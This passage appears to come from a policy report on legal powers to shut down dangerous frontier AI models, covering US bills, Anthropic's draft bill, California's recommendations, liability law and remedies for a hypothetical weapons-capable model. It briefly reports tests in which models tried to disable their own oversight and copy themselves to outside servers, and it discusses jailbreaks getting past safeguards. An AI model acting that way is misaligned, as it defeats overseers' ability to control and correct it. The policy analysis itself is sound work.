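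Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that by the end of November Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes. The July text would stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns the emergency power.

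Both bills expire when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Lieu plans to keep pushing for the Kill Switch Act. The paper describes the prospects for any AI law as uncertain while different parties control Congress and the White House.

### The SAFE AI outline and proposals in the Senate

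Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. Jacobs also describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". States could adopt stronger rules.

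This trigger sounds closer to the FRONTIER Act's than to the Kill Switch Act's, because a danger can exist before an incident. But the sponsors are still seeking advice on the bill's text, and much will depend on what "immediate" means. A model that could help someone build a weapon over several months is a serious danger but may not be an immediate one.

In the Senate, Mark Warner has used the same name, SAFE AI Act, for a different proposal, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead a process for testing models. Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to promptly report dangerous cyber capabilities and failures of critical safeguards, which would help with notification. In September, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, introducing a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until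 a new federal agency exists. The pause would apply without anyone having to show that a particular model was dangerous.

### California's recommendations

Governor Newsom released the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and requiring developers to have verified protocols for shutting down their models. It also recommends that California set its own minimum safety standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and have the power to cap recursive self-improvement.

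These powers would fill the largest gap in SB 53, and they could have effects well beyond California. Several of the largest developers are based there, and a company under a state order might find it easier to switch a model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. But the legislature would first have to turn the recommendations into law, and Newsom leaves office in January.

### Why developers would have to build an off switch first

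California's legislature passed an earlier version of this duty in 2024 in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. Two years later, his administration is recommending shutdown protocols.

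Requiring developers to build more precise controls in advance, such as the ability to suspend particular users or patterns of use, would let officials order something less drastic than a complete shutdown. Anthropic's shutdown in June was quick even without such a requirement, but the company had to cut off everyone because it couldn't single out foreign users.

Preparation matters even more for agents, because their activity may continue on other people's computers. To stop an agent, the developer has to know where it has been, which requires good records from the start. A shutdown mechanism is also of little use if the model can interfere with it. In controlled tests, models have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers, as Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute notes in support of the Kill Switch Act.

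Customers also need to be prepared for a shutdown. The Kill Switch Act directs Homeland Security, when it writes the detailed rules, to consider whether to require a backup for them and whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

However, the act doesn't expressly require developers to test any of these systems. It requires them to maintain the capability, directs Homeland Security to publish voluntary standards, and provides for a compliance check only after an order. California's call for verified protocols is better on this point. Tesla's and Waymo's updates showed that a remedy can be in place and still not work. A developer that has never practised a shutdown might discover during an emergency that a forgotten copy of the model is still running.

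Developers can't shut down copies of an open-weight model that they don't control. SB 1047 therefore limited a full shutdown to models and copies under the developer's control. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer access through a programming interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism, so it probably doesn't apply to a company that only publishes weights. A law that required developers to be able to shut down every copy would effectively ban publishing the weights of any model it covered.

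## The case for a narrower power, an earlier check or no new power

Many people who worry about dangerous AI models don't want an agency head to be able to shut one down. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge first. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would give the developer time to repair a model before officials restricted it. Third Way, another think tank, wants a mandatory review before release, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes a government shutdown power altogether. The weapons-capable model is a hard case for all of them, because nobody can repair it, the evaluator found the danger only after release, and nobody knows of a planned attack.

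### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text in Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the results and submit to independent evaluation.

It would also let a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C. suspend a model at Commerce's request. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Commerce would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from one of three causes:

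- the creation or release of a biological weapon
- a cyberattack
- a model that evades its developer's controls.

No other federal department, agency or official could suspend a model.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should hold Commerce to a meaningful standard. He wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace dangers. He also pointed out that the thresholds come from California law.

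The events of June make this a strong argument. Commerce took two models offline without publishing a standard, while the administration was already in a dispute with their developer. A judge would have had no part in that dispute and could have asked for the government's evidence in writing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act but can see why. In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock observes that the emergency power and the power to write detailed rules would be the easiest for a president who disliked a particular AI company to abuse.

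However, the draft has the same weakness as the Kill Switch Act. Cimino says the draft doesn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers, so an administration that wanted to punish a company would presumably send another private letter instead of going to a judge.

### Objections to the draft

The weapons-capable model meets most of the draft's conditions. A biological weapon is one of the three causes, and it could easily kill more than 50 people. The condition in doubt is that the risk be "imminent". The developer's lawyers would point out that nobody was known to be building a weapon. If the judge agreed, the model could stay online until an attack was close, and even then the government might not know about the attack. The outside evaluators that developers must engage under the bill would face the same question, because they have to report a risk to Commerce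 only if they consider it imminent, in which case they have 72 hours to do so.

The borrowed thresholds also serve a different purpose in California. Under SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and the definition helps determine what developers must plan for and report. Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers to determine when the government may act, but also requires the risk to be imminent. It seems reasonable to set a higher bar for stopping a model than for reporting on it, but officials should still be able to meet that bar while there is time to prevent the harm.

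Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the bill would not let the government act against fraud or a model likely to kill only a few people. This gap is less worrying than it sounds because ordinary lawsuits and consumer-protection law can deal with many smaller harms, and Cimino says the draft leaves those remedies in place. Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face are a bigger problem. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Commerce wouldn't have to wait for that much harm, but it would have to convince a judge that agents that had done modest damage were about to do catastrophic damage.

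Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the draft and found further obstacles. Commerce would have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to that explanation. The judge would also have to consider how a restriction would hurt the developer and others, but the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model online. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make it harder for a court to block a frontier model than it is now. Cimino accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used" and said Anthropic was open to discussing it.

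Mowshowitz would reverse the order, so that a developer takes the model down first and argues afterwards. He notes that the workplace-safety law to which Cimino compared the draft already allows something close to this, because a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer is notified. Requiring a judge's approval therefore doesn't have to mean a long delay. If Anthropic's bill borrowed this feature too, it would address much of his criticism.

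Commerce would also depend on evaluators whom the developers choose and pay. The draft forbids tying payment to the result and requires evaluators to register, but not to hold a licence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Bullock expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. He prefers the draft to the FRONTIER Act in one respect, because it gives evaluators better access to information. That access is of little use, however, if a developer can hire an evaluator who does not examine the model thoroughly.

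The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Calvin reads it as stopping states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. On that reading, California couldn't adopt the emergency shutdown power that Governor Newsom's report recommends, and a state judge couldn't order the weapons-capable model withdrawn as a public nuisance. Anthropic has promised to rewrite this part. Cimino wants to make clear that states can regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model, which is different from letting a state order the shutdown.

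### A regulated company writing its own limits

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out a conflict of interest, since Anthropic wrote the bill and is one of the companies it would regulate. There is some evidence that this affected the terms. Newsquawk, a market news service, relayed a report by Punchbowl News that three senators (John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar) had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI. According to the report, disagreements with Anthropic put that bill on hold, partly because the company objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek injunctions. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with the terms of the leaked draft.

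The draft is also weaker in places than the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic published in June. Under one option in the framework, an agency could seek a remedy if a risk assessment found that a deployed model posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with its safeguards on. The framework doesn't require that risk to be imminent, so the weapons-capable model would probably qualify. It lists court approval as one of several possible protections against overreach, and suggests that in an emergency an agency might impose a provisional remedy that would lapse unless a court upheld it. It also advises Congress not to override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, a critic of the draft whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that by this standard Anthropic's own bill shouldn't override any state law.

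Some details count in Anthropic's favour. It took the thresholds from an existing law, and after the summer's incidents it extended the court's power to models that a developer uses only internally. Mowshowitz calls this a big improvement and thinks earlier proposals could not realistically have included such a power. But the heavy burden of proof and the limits on state courts protect Anthropic the most, and its critics have found these terms the hardest to defend. Congress could keep the court's role and drop both terms.

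Anthropic's position has changed since October. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with five principles for AI legislation. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, reports that Amodei wants government-approved testing and outside audits that could block the deployment of unsafe systems. Under his proposal, companies could train or deploy more capable models only if they met matching safety standards. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing, states could adopt stricter rules, and companies that followed the rules would remain liable for harm.

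These principles would fix several of the draft's weaknesses, including its unlicensed evaluators and its limits on states. But Amodei calls them "an early outline", and a bill would still have to settle whether an agency or a judge makes the final decision. Some members of Congress want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar's reply that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

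### Repair first

Michelle Lopes Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, thinks the government should have treated the Fable 5 jailbreak like a flaw in ordinary software. Security researchers usually report such a flaw privately to the company, which then has a set time to fix it before anyone makes it public. In Maldonado's version, the government would tell the developer about the jailbreak in confidence and give it a fixed period to strengthen its safeguards and verify that the fix worked. Officials would impose restrictions only if that failed, starting with narrow ones such as requiring extra safeguards on the particular behaviour or limiting the most capable models to approved users.

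She would also give developers written notice, a chance to respond and a right of appeal, and give legal protection to researchers who look for flaws in good faith. She wants a common system for rating jailbreaks, like the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so that "severe risk" means the same thing to a regulator and a developer. In June the two sides couldn't agree on how serious the jailbreak was, and a shared scale would at least have made their disagreement more specific.

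A repair-first rule would have suited the Fable 5 case well. Anthropic built a new classifier in less than three weeks, and its customers could have kept using the model while it did so. If the company was right that the jailbreak had revealed only minor, known flaws, the delay would have done little harm. David Sacks says officials did ask for a fix before they acted, and that Amodei refused. A statute with a fixed repair period would have made it much easier to tell whether the company had refused a reasonable request.

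When no fix exists, a repair period only postpones the decision. Deadlines work for ordinary software because the researcher may publish the flaw once the deadline passes, which for Google's security team is normally after 90 days. Nobody should publish instructions for getting a model to help with a biological weapon, so a deadline for this kind of flaw needs to be backed by an official order. A repair-first policy therefore still requires a power to shut the model down if the deadline passes without a fix. Maldonado accepts this. She asks Congress for "clear statutory authority" and makes an exception to the gradual approach for "a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

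The weapons-capable model would presumably fall under that exception at once. Her intermediate steps would be of limited help. To block biology questions from ordinary users, the developer would need a filter that recognised those questions, and in our example every filter lets some of the dangerous guidance through. Limiting the whole model to vetted institutions, as Commerce did with Mythos 5, would be more reliable, but for most users it would amount to a shutdown.

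Maldonado would also require the government to show that a capability wasn't already available from open-weight or foreign models before restricting an American one. Otherwise, she argues, users would move to models that no American authority can patch or switch off. This is a fair point about determined experts, who can run an open model themselves. It is weaker for the moderately skilled person in our example, who may be able to use a chatbot but not set up a very large model on rented computers.

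### A check before release

In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) makes Third Way's case for compulsory review. He thinks voluntary testing has made decisions about models depend on each company's relationship with the White House. Under his proposal, an independent evaluator would decide whether a new frontier model was safe to release, and a model that failed would stay off the market. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first. He criticises the FRONTIER Act because it requires auditing but doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

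The reviewer could be either CAISI (the government's testing centre) or a licensed private company. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but a president could interfere with its decisions. Private reviewers would be more independent of the White House, but the developers would pay them. In either case, Sexton wants Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. The industry group NetChoice objects even to compulsory audits, arguing that they could expose developers' trade secrets, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

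Sexton compares his proposal to the vetting of cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Cars are a poor example because American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Medical devices are a better example because the FDA requires evidence that each of the riskiest new devices is safe and effective before it goes on sale. Many less risky devices go through a quicker review, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

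Developers would want a similar shortcut, since they release new versions every few months and the FDA can be very slow. Sexton cites a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. But the shortcut would be risky for AI. Each version of a model can differ only slightly from the last, and a later version can still be far more capable than the one the reviewers tested. Even a small change in training can produce an ability that nobody planned.

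A review also can't find every danger. The FDA had cleared Philips's breathing machines for sale, and the Federal Aviation Administration had certified the 737 MAX but later had to ground it. The weapons capability in our example came to light months after release, perhaps because someone found a better way of prompting the model. The government had tested Fable 5's safeguards, but Commerce still acted three days after the model's release.

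Sexton recognises this problem. He calls a finding of safety "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and wants decisions to be time-limited and reversible, with oversight continuing after release. His memo doesn't set out who could withdraw a clearance or how fast, the details a notified official would most need. The clearance would still be useful because officials could threaten to revoke it, as the FDA did with Endo's opioid painkiller.

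In June, Amodei also favoured a system like the one for aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under his proposal, models would have to pass technical inspections before release, and an agency could block or pull those with unacceptable risks. This combination is better than a review alone, but if inspections began only when a company was preparing to release a model, it would still have missed the attack on Hugging Face, because one of the models involved was in internal testing.

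### No new power

One of Thierer's objections to the AI Kill Switch Act is that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately to solve a cyber intrusion. The attack on Hugging Face supports him, since Homeland Security wouldn't have known which company to send an order to for the first four days. An order is much more useful against a danger that lasts. If the weapons-capable model stays online for months, a shutdown in the third week still prevents most of the misuse.

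He also thinks officials would misuse the power, and that it is especially dangerous when it covers technology people use to communicate. Reason compares the Kill Switch Act to the "internet kill switch" proposed in 2010, which failed partly because people feared government control over speech. After June, this worry is no longer hypothetical, but rejecting a new statute would leave in place the export controls that Commerce used. The sponsors of the 2010 bill similarly argued that the Communications Act already gave the president broader powers over networks, which their bill would have limited.

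Thierer's third argument is that companies would aim only to meet the legal minimum, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety", when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. This can happen with detailed rules, such as a list of tests that every developer must pass. The argument applies less to a shutdown power, because completing a checklist doesn't protect a developer from an order if its model is still dangerous. A legal minimum also doesn't always stop companies from doing more. For example, carmakers must meet federal safety standards but still compete for good crash-test ratings.

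Thierer's last argument is that the Kill Switch Act could put American developers at a disadvantage, because American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. He points to commercial drones, where years of approvals and paperwork held back American companies while China came to dominate the market. That is a better argument against Third Way's compulsory review than against a shutdown power, which would rarely affect a company whose models were safe. Amodei would respond to Chinese competition by tightening controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, which he thinks would give American developers enough of a lead to be more careful.

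Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier propose the most developed alternative to compulsion, a voluntary testing period. They imagine a company releasing a model with strong hacking abilities days before an election. Politicians could then blame the model for a contested result, and the company would have no good answer if it had skipped federal testing. In return for cooperation, CISA would have to protect what companies told it as carefully as it protects reports from security researchers.

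The White House adopted part of the idea in its June executive order. According to Bullock, the order called for the National Security Agency to lead a voluntary programme to evaluate models' hacking abilities before release. The prospect of voluntary testing evidently didn't reassure officials enough to stop them using force against Anthropic that month, although Ball and Frazier could reply that the programme had barely begun.

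The proposal would do little about the weapons-capable model, because the testing period would have ended months before the evaluator found anything, and the developer could refuse to do more. Its legal objection to compulsory vetting concerns only what the president can impose alone, so it doesn't apply to a law passed by Congress.

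## Whether a dangerous capability would count as a defect, and what the remedy would be

People who would repair a dangerous model first and people who would shut it down disagree partly about what is wrong with it. If a filter fails, the model has something like an ordinary defect, and its developer can try to fix it. If the model works as its developer intended and a criminal uses it to plan an attack, most American courts would probably not call it defective. AI laws and bills avoid this problem by regulating risks instead of defects, but only the EU's AI Act and the FRONTIER Act seem likely to let officials act on a dangerous capability before someone uses it to cause harm.

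### What courts mean by a defect

A toaster with a loose wire has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from its maker's design. If every toaster of that type is dangerous, the defect is in the design. An AI model's weapons capability would have to be a design defect, since every copy of the model has it.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, published an influential summary of product liability law in 1998. Under its test, someone alleging a design defect must usually show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Some states also let juries decide whether a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

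The need for an alternative is a serious obstacle in our example, because the developer can't remove the capability without ruining the model. A claimant could point to a better filter, or to a rival model that was just as useful and didn't help with weapons. If neither existed, the claim would probably fail. The Institute makes a narrow exception for products with so little value and so much danger that nobody should sell them, such as exploding cigars, but a model that millions of people use for work doesn't fit that exception.

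It is also unclear whether a model's answers are a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a guide to wild mushrooms were not, although two readers who relied on it had needed liver transplants. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, but only over the design of its app and not over the ideas its chatbots expressed. Instructions for making a weapon look much like the ideas excluded in both cases. New EU liability rules partly settle the question by explicitly covering software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

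### Products that criminals misuse

American courts have usually refused to hold companies responsible when criminals use a working product to hurt people. In 1993 a gunman on a Long Island commuter train killed six people with bullets that expand on impact and cause worse wounds. Victims sued the manufacturer, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that the bullets weren't defective, because they were designed to expand. Congress later barred most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their guns.

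Fertiliser is a closer comparison because it has a peaceful main use. After the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, victims and property owners sued fertiliser manufacturers for not using additives that would have made their products harder to detonate. Federal appeals courts rejected both cases, partly because they thought that the bombers had legally caused the explosions and that the manufacturers could not have foreseen them.

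An AI developer would cite these cases, but it would struggle to argue that this kind of attack was unforeseeable, because frontier developers test whether their models can help people make weapons and publish the results. Developers can also see and screen what customers ask a hosted model to do, whereas a fertiliser company loses track of a bag after selling it.

Legal scholars disagree about how much product law can do about dangerous AI models. Catherine Sharkey of New York University has argued for applying product liability to AI, and her work on online platforms favours holding responsible whoever can prevent an injury at the lowest cost. For a hosted model, that will often be the developer. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, doubts that existing liability rules would adequately address catastrophic risks. He proposes that courts treat developing the most advanced models as an abnormally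 dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. A company would then pay for the harm it caused even if it had been careful and its product had no defect.

The word "defect" fits a failed safeguard quite well, and Maldonado's proposal to handle jailbreaks like software flaws makes sense for that case. It fits the underlying capability badly, because knowledge that helps a student understand how viruses spread may also help someone make a virus more dangerous. If the law treated such knowledge as a defect, every model that was good at biology might eventually count as defective. That doesn't mean officials should leave a model with dangerous capabilities alone. The American Law Institute observes that courts have generally left it to legislatures and agencies to decide whether companies should sell whole categories of useful but dangerous products.

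### How the CPSC, NHTSA and FDA tests would apply

None of these agencies has applied its recall test to a frontier model, so their likely conclusions are inferences.

The CPSC would ask whether the model had a defect that created a substantial risk of injury to the public. Under the agency's rules, its staff consider a product's usefulness, the nature of the risk and how foreseeable misuse is. One example in the rules is a kite made of a material that conducts electricity. The material makes the kite prettier but also more likely to electrocute someone if it touches a power line, and the CPSC considers this a design defect. It could similarly find a defect in an ability that makes a model both useful and dangerous. The developer would reply that a kite maker can choose another material, whereas removing the ability would also make the model less useful.

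Officials can disagree about whether misuse makes a product defective, as they did over the small, powerful magnets that Zen Magnets sold as desk toys. The magnets worked as intended, but children swallowed them and suffered severe internal injuries. In 2016 an administrative law judge mostly rejected the CPSC staff's case, because he didn't consider the magnets defective when sold with proper warnings. The commissioners overruled him the next year. Warnings would be even less useful for the weapons-capable model, because the people it endangers aren't the ones reading them.

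NHTSA would ask whether a defect in the model exposed the public to an unreasonable risk of death or injury. The agency has been reluctant to treat crime as a product defect. Thieves learned from online videos that they could start many Kia and Hyundai cars with a USB cable, because the cars lacked a common anti-theft device. By February 2023 NHTSA knew of at least 14 crashes and eight deaths involving these thefts. A group of attorneys general led by California's Rob Bonta asked for a recall. NHTSA declined, and noted that its theft standard did not account for criminals breaking open the steering column. The companies offered a free software update anyway, which roughly halved theft claims for the cars that received it.

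The FDA's test for medical devices doesn't require a defect, but officials would have to find a reasonable probability that the model would cause serious harm or death. The FDA's rules define a reasonable probability as "more likely than not". Nobody could show that an attack using this particular model was more likely than not, so officials probably couldn't use the FDA's quick stop order. A regulator concerned about a small chance of mass death needs a test that considers the size of the harm as well as its probability.

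### One finding under five AI laws and bills

Suppose the weapons-capable model has ten million users and runs only on computers its developer controls. Tests show that it gives expert-level help with a biological attack, and the developer would have to retrain it to remove the capability. No harm has occurred. In the table, "inferred" marks a legal interpretation that no court or agency has confirmed.

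| Law or bill | Must anyone report the finding? | Does it meet the test for action? | What could officials order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, because no listed incident has occurred (inferred) | It fits the definition of catastrophic risk, but the law contains no test for stopping a model | Nothing; the attorney general can seek penalties if the developer breaks its own safety framework |
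| EU AI Act | Not as a serious incident; a developer that signed the code of practice would probably have to update its risk report (inferred) | Probably, after an evaluation (inferred) | Stronger safeguards, restricted supply, withdrawal or recall within the EU, with fines for refusal |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | No, because no covered incident has occurred (inferred) | No (inferred) | Nothing until an incident occurs |
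| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The outside verifier of a very large developer must, if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk and inadequate mitigation | Probably, if a risk that exists now counts as imminent (inferred) | Suspension or restriction of all or part of the model's development, release or internal use |
| Anthropic's draft | A registered evaluator must, if it considers the risk imminent | Doubtful without evidence of a planned attack (inferred) | Suspension by a federal judge at Commerce's request |

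The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doesn't require the developer to report the finding, but it protects some employees who do. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the state attorney general or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. An engineer who repeated the evaluator's test could therefore report the result even if the company chose not to.

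The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty is weaker than the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office suggests. The House text directs Commerce to create a channel for such reports, but the only regular submission it clearly requires is a summary of risks from internal use. A developer could argue that it didn't have to report a danger that came from public use, though Congress could close this gap by adding one sentence to the bill.

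Developers would also dispute what counts as dangerous help. SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, while the FRONTIER Act covers assistance that is "not publicly available". Both exclude information available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer might argue that every fact in the model's answers appears in some scientific paper. The evaluator could reply that no paper explains why a particular person's experiment failed. The evaluator seems to have the better argument, because this kind of guidance is often what an unskilled person lacks.

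That exclusion also affects Maldonado's proposal to compare an American model with open-weight and foreign ones before restricting it. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a developer can't rely on the exclusion merely because a rival's model gives the same information. This is probably right for a legal definition, since otherwise the developers of two equally dangerous models could each claim the exclusion by citing the other's model. A regulator should still consider the rival model when choosing a remedy, because withdrawing only one model may achieve little.

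Whether a law applies can also depend on the kind of weapon. If the same tests had shown expert help with a nerve agent, Anthropic's draft bill apparently wouldn't apply, as described in BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, however, both cover chemical weapons.

The European Commission wouldn't have to prove that the model had malfunctioned, because *Article 55* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities". A user's criminal purpose doesn't obviously exempt the developer.

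The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the weighing of risks and benefits that courts use in design cases. Outside verifiers would have to assess whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that its expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model added a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll would be ten deaths a year, and the benefits to ten million users might well be greater. If the added chance were one in 100, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. Experts could easily disagree by that much, so two honest verifiers might reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The Secretary's power to issue an emergency order doesn't expressly depend on this weighing.

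### Possible remedies

Retraining is the only real repair, and it could take months. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute trained fairly small models on data from which they had removed material about dangerous biology. The models were much worse at answering questions about the subject and hard to retrain in it, with no noticeable loss of general ability. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so a model with access to a search engine might regain some of the dangerous capability. It is also uncertain how well the method would work on the largest models. Officials would have to choose another remedy while the developer retrained the model.

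**Stronger safeguards** would let all ten million people keep using the model, but the capability would remain, and a persistent user might still reach it. Even a filter that blocked 99 percent of attempts may not be enough. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, though real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can ban an account after the first few.

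Officials would need skilled testers and many attempts to verify new safeguards. If 300 varied attempts all fail, the testers can be about 95 percent confident only that fewer than one in 100 similar attempts would succeed. An AI regulator could model its standard on the CPSC's rule for disposable cigarette lighters, under which a lighter passes if at least 85 percent of the young children in a test panel can't operate it. The regulator could set a much higher pass rate, but it would have to keep testing, because people who discover a new jailbreak can share it online. The European Commission's access to source code would help its officials find out whether the safeguards worked or the testers had missed something.

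**Access for vetted users only**, the arrangement under which Mythos 5 returned, would shut out nearly all ten million users and remove most of the risk from anonymous members of the public. The risk from insiders and stolen accounts would remain. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, and he would have passed almost any vetting.

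Officials could compare the list of approved users with the developer's access records, and try to gain access with false or borrowed identities. They should also look for people who split a dangerous project among several accounts. Since 2006, Americans buying cold medicines that contain pseudoephedrine, which can be made into methamphetamine, have had to show identification and stay within purchase limits. Methamphetamine makers responded by recruiting groups of people who each bought a legal amount.

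**A return to an earlier model** would keep most users working, and the U.S. House's Kill Switch Act lists it among the measures Homeland Security must consider when writing rules. But the dangerous model would remain on the developer's computers. The earlier model might also be less safe than people assume, particularly if the evaluator found the capability through a new way of prompting that nobody had tried on older models. Officials should repeat the evaluator's test on the earlier model before approving the change. They could then record a digital fingerprint of the approved model's file and inspect the developer's servers to check that the same file is running there. Questioning the model from outside wouldn't be enough, because a filter can make a newer model look like an older one.

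**Full withdrawal** protects the public from ordinary misuse of a hosted model better than any other remedy, but it also takes the most away from users. Officials could easily confirm that public access had ended by sending the model requests, but they would need the developer's computing records and access to its staff to find out whether it was still using the model internally. They would also have to check any cloud companies that ran the model for the developer. The developer would still have the weights, which the Kill Switch Act would require it to preserve. Preserving them makes sense because investigators may need to test the model again, but somebody would have to guard them.

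The best remedy for the model in our example is probably for the developer to return ordinary users to an earlier model, provided that model has passed the evaluator's test, and to retrain the newer one while letting a small number of vetted researchers use it. If the earlier model also failed the test, full withdrawal would be justified. A recall normally begins with a public notice describing the hazard, but here the notice should come after access is restricted and leave out the details, since an early or detailed notice would tell criminals which model to use.

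All these remedies assume that the developer controls the model. An order can stop a developer from distributing an open-weight model, but it can't retrieve the copies others have made. An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act together with them. Someone with no connection to the developer who had already downloaded the model would probably not be bound. Officials could ask websites to remove the model, but private copies would survive. Foreign models would be even harder to recall. A news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Lieu describes American officials and AI executives considering whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which are quickly catching up with American ones. Such a restriction might keep American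 companies from offering these models, but the files would still exist abroad.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be an experiment that measured how much the model helps people. Researchers could randomly assign people without specialist training to use either the model or a search engine and older models, then ask both groups to carry out harmless laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those needed for the dangerous ones. If the groups did equally well, the case for withdrawal would be much weaker, even if the model scored highly on written tests. If the people with the model did far better, its developer could no longer argue that it only repeats what is already public. The experiment should test the model both with and without its safeguards, because a large difference would show that better filters were worth trying.

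Evidence about alternatives would help regulators decide whether a dangerous capability is a defect. NHTSA's case against Tesla's Autopilot was stronger because rival systems handled drivers' inattention better. If another developer had a model that was equally good at medicine and ordinary biology but consistently failed to help with weapons, the dangerous model's developer would find it much harder to argue that no one could have built a better one. Regulators would also want to know what users would lose under each remedy. A developer could measure this by comparing how often people complete ordinary work with the new model, the filtered version and the earlier one.

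Even with all these results, people who accept the same estimate of the danger could still disagree about whether a company should stop selling a useful product because a few customers might commit terrible crimes with it. Congress has protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, but it has also made stores keep some cold medicines behind the counter because they can be used to make methamphetamine.

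## How much proof, how fast, and who decides

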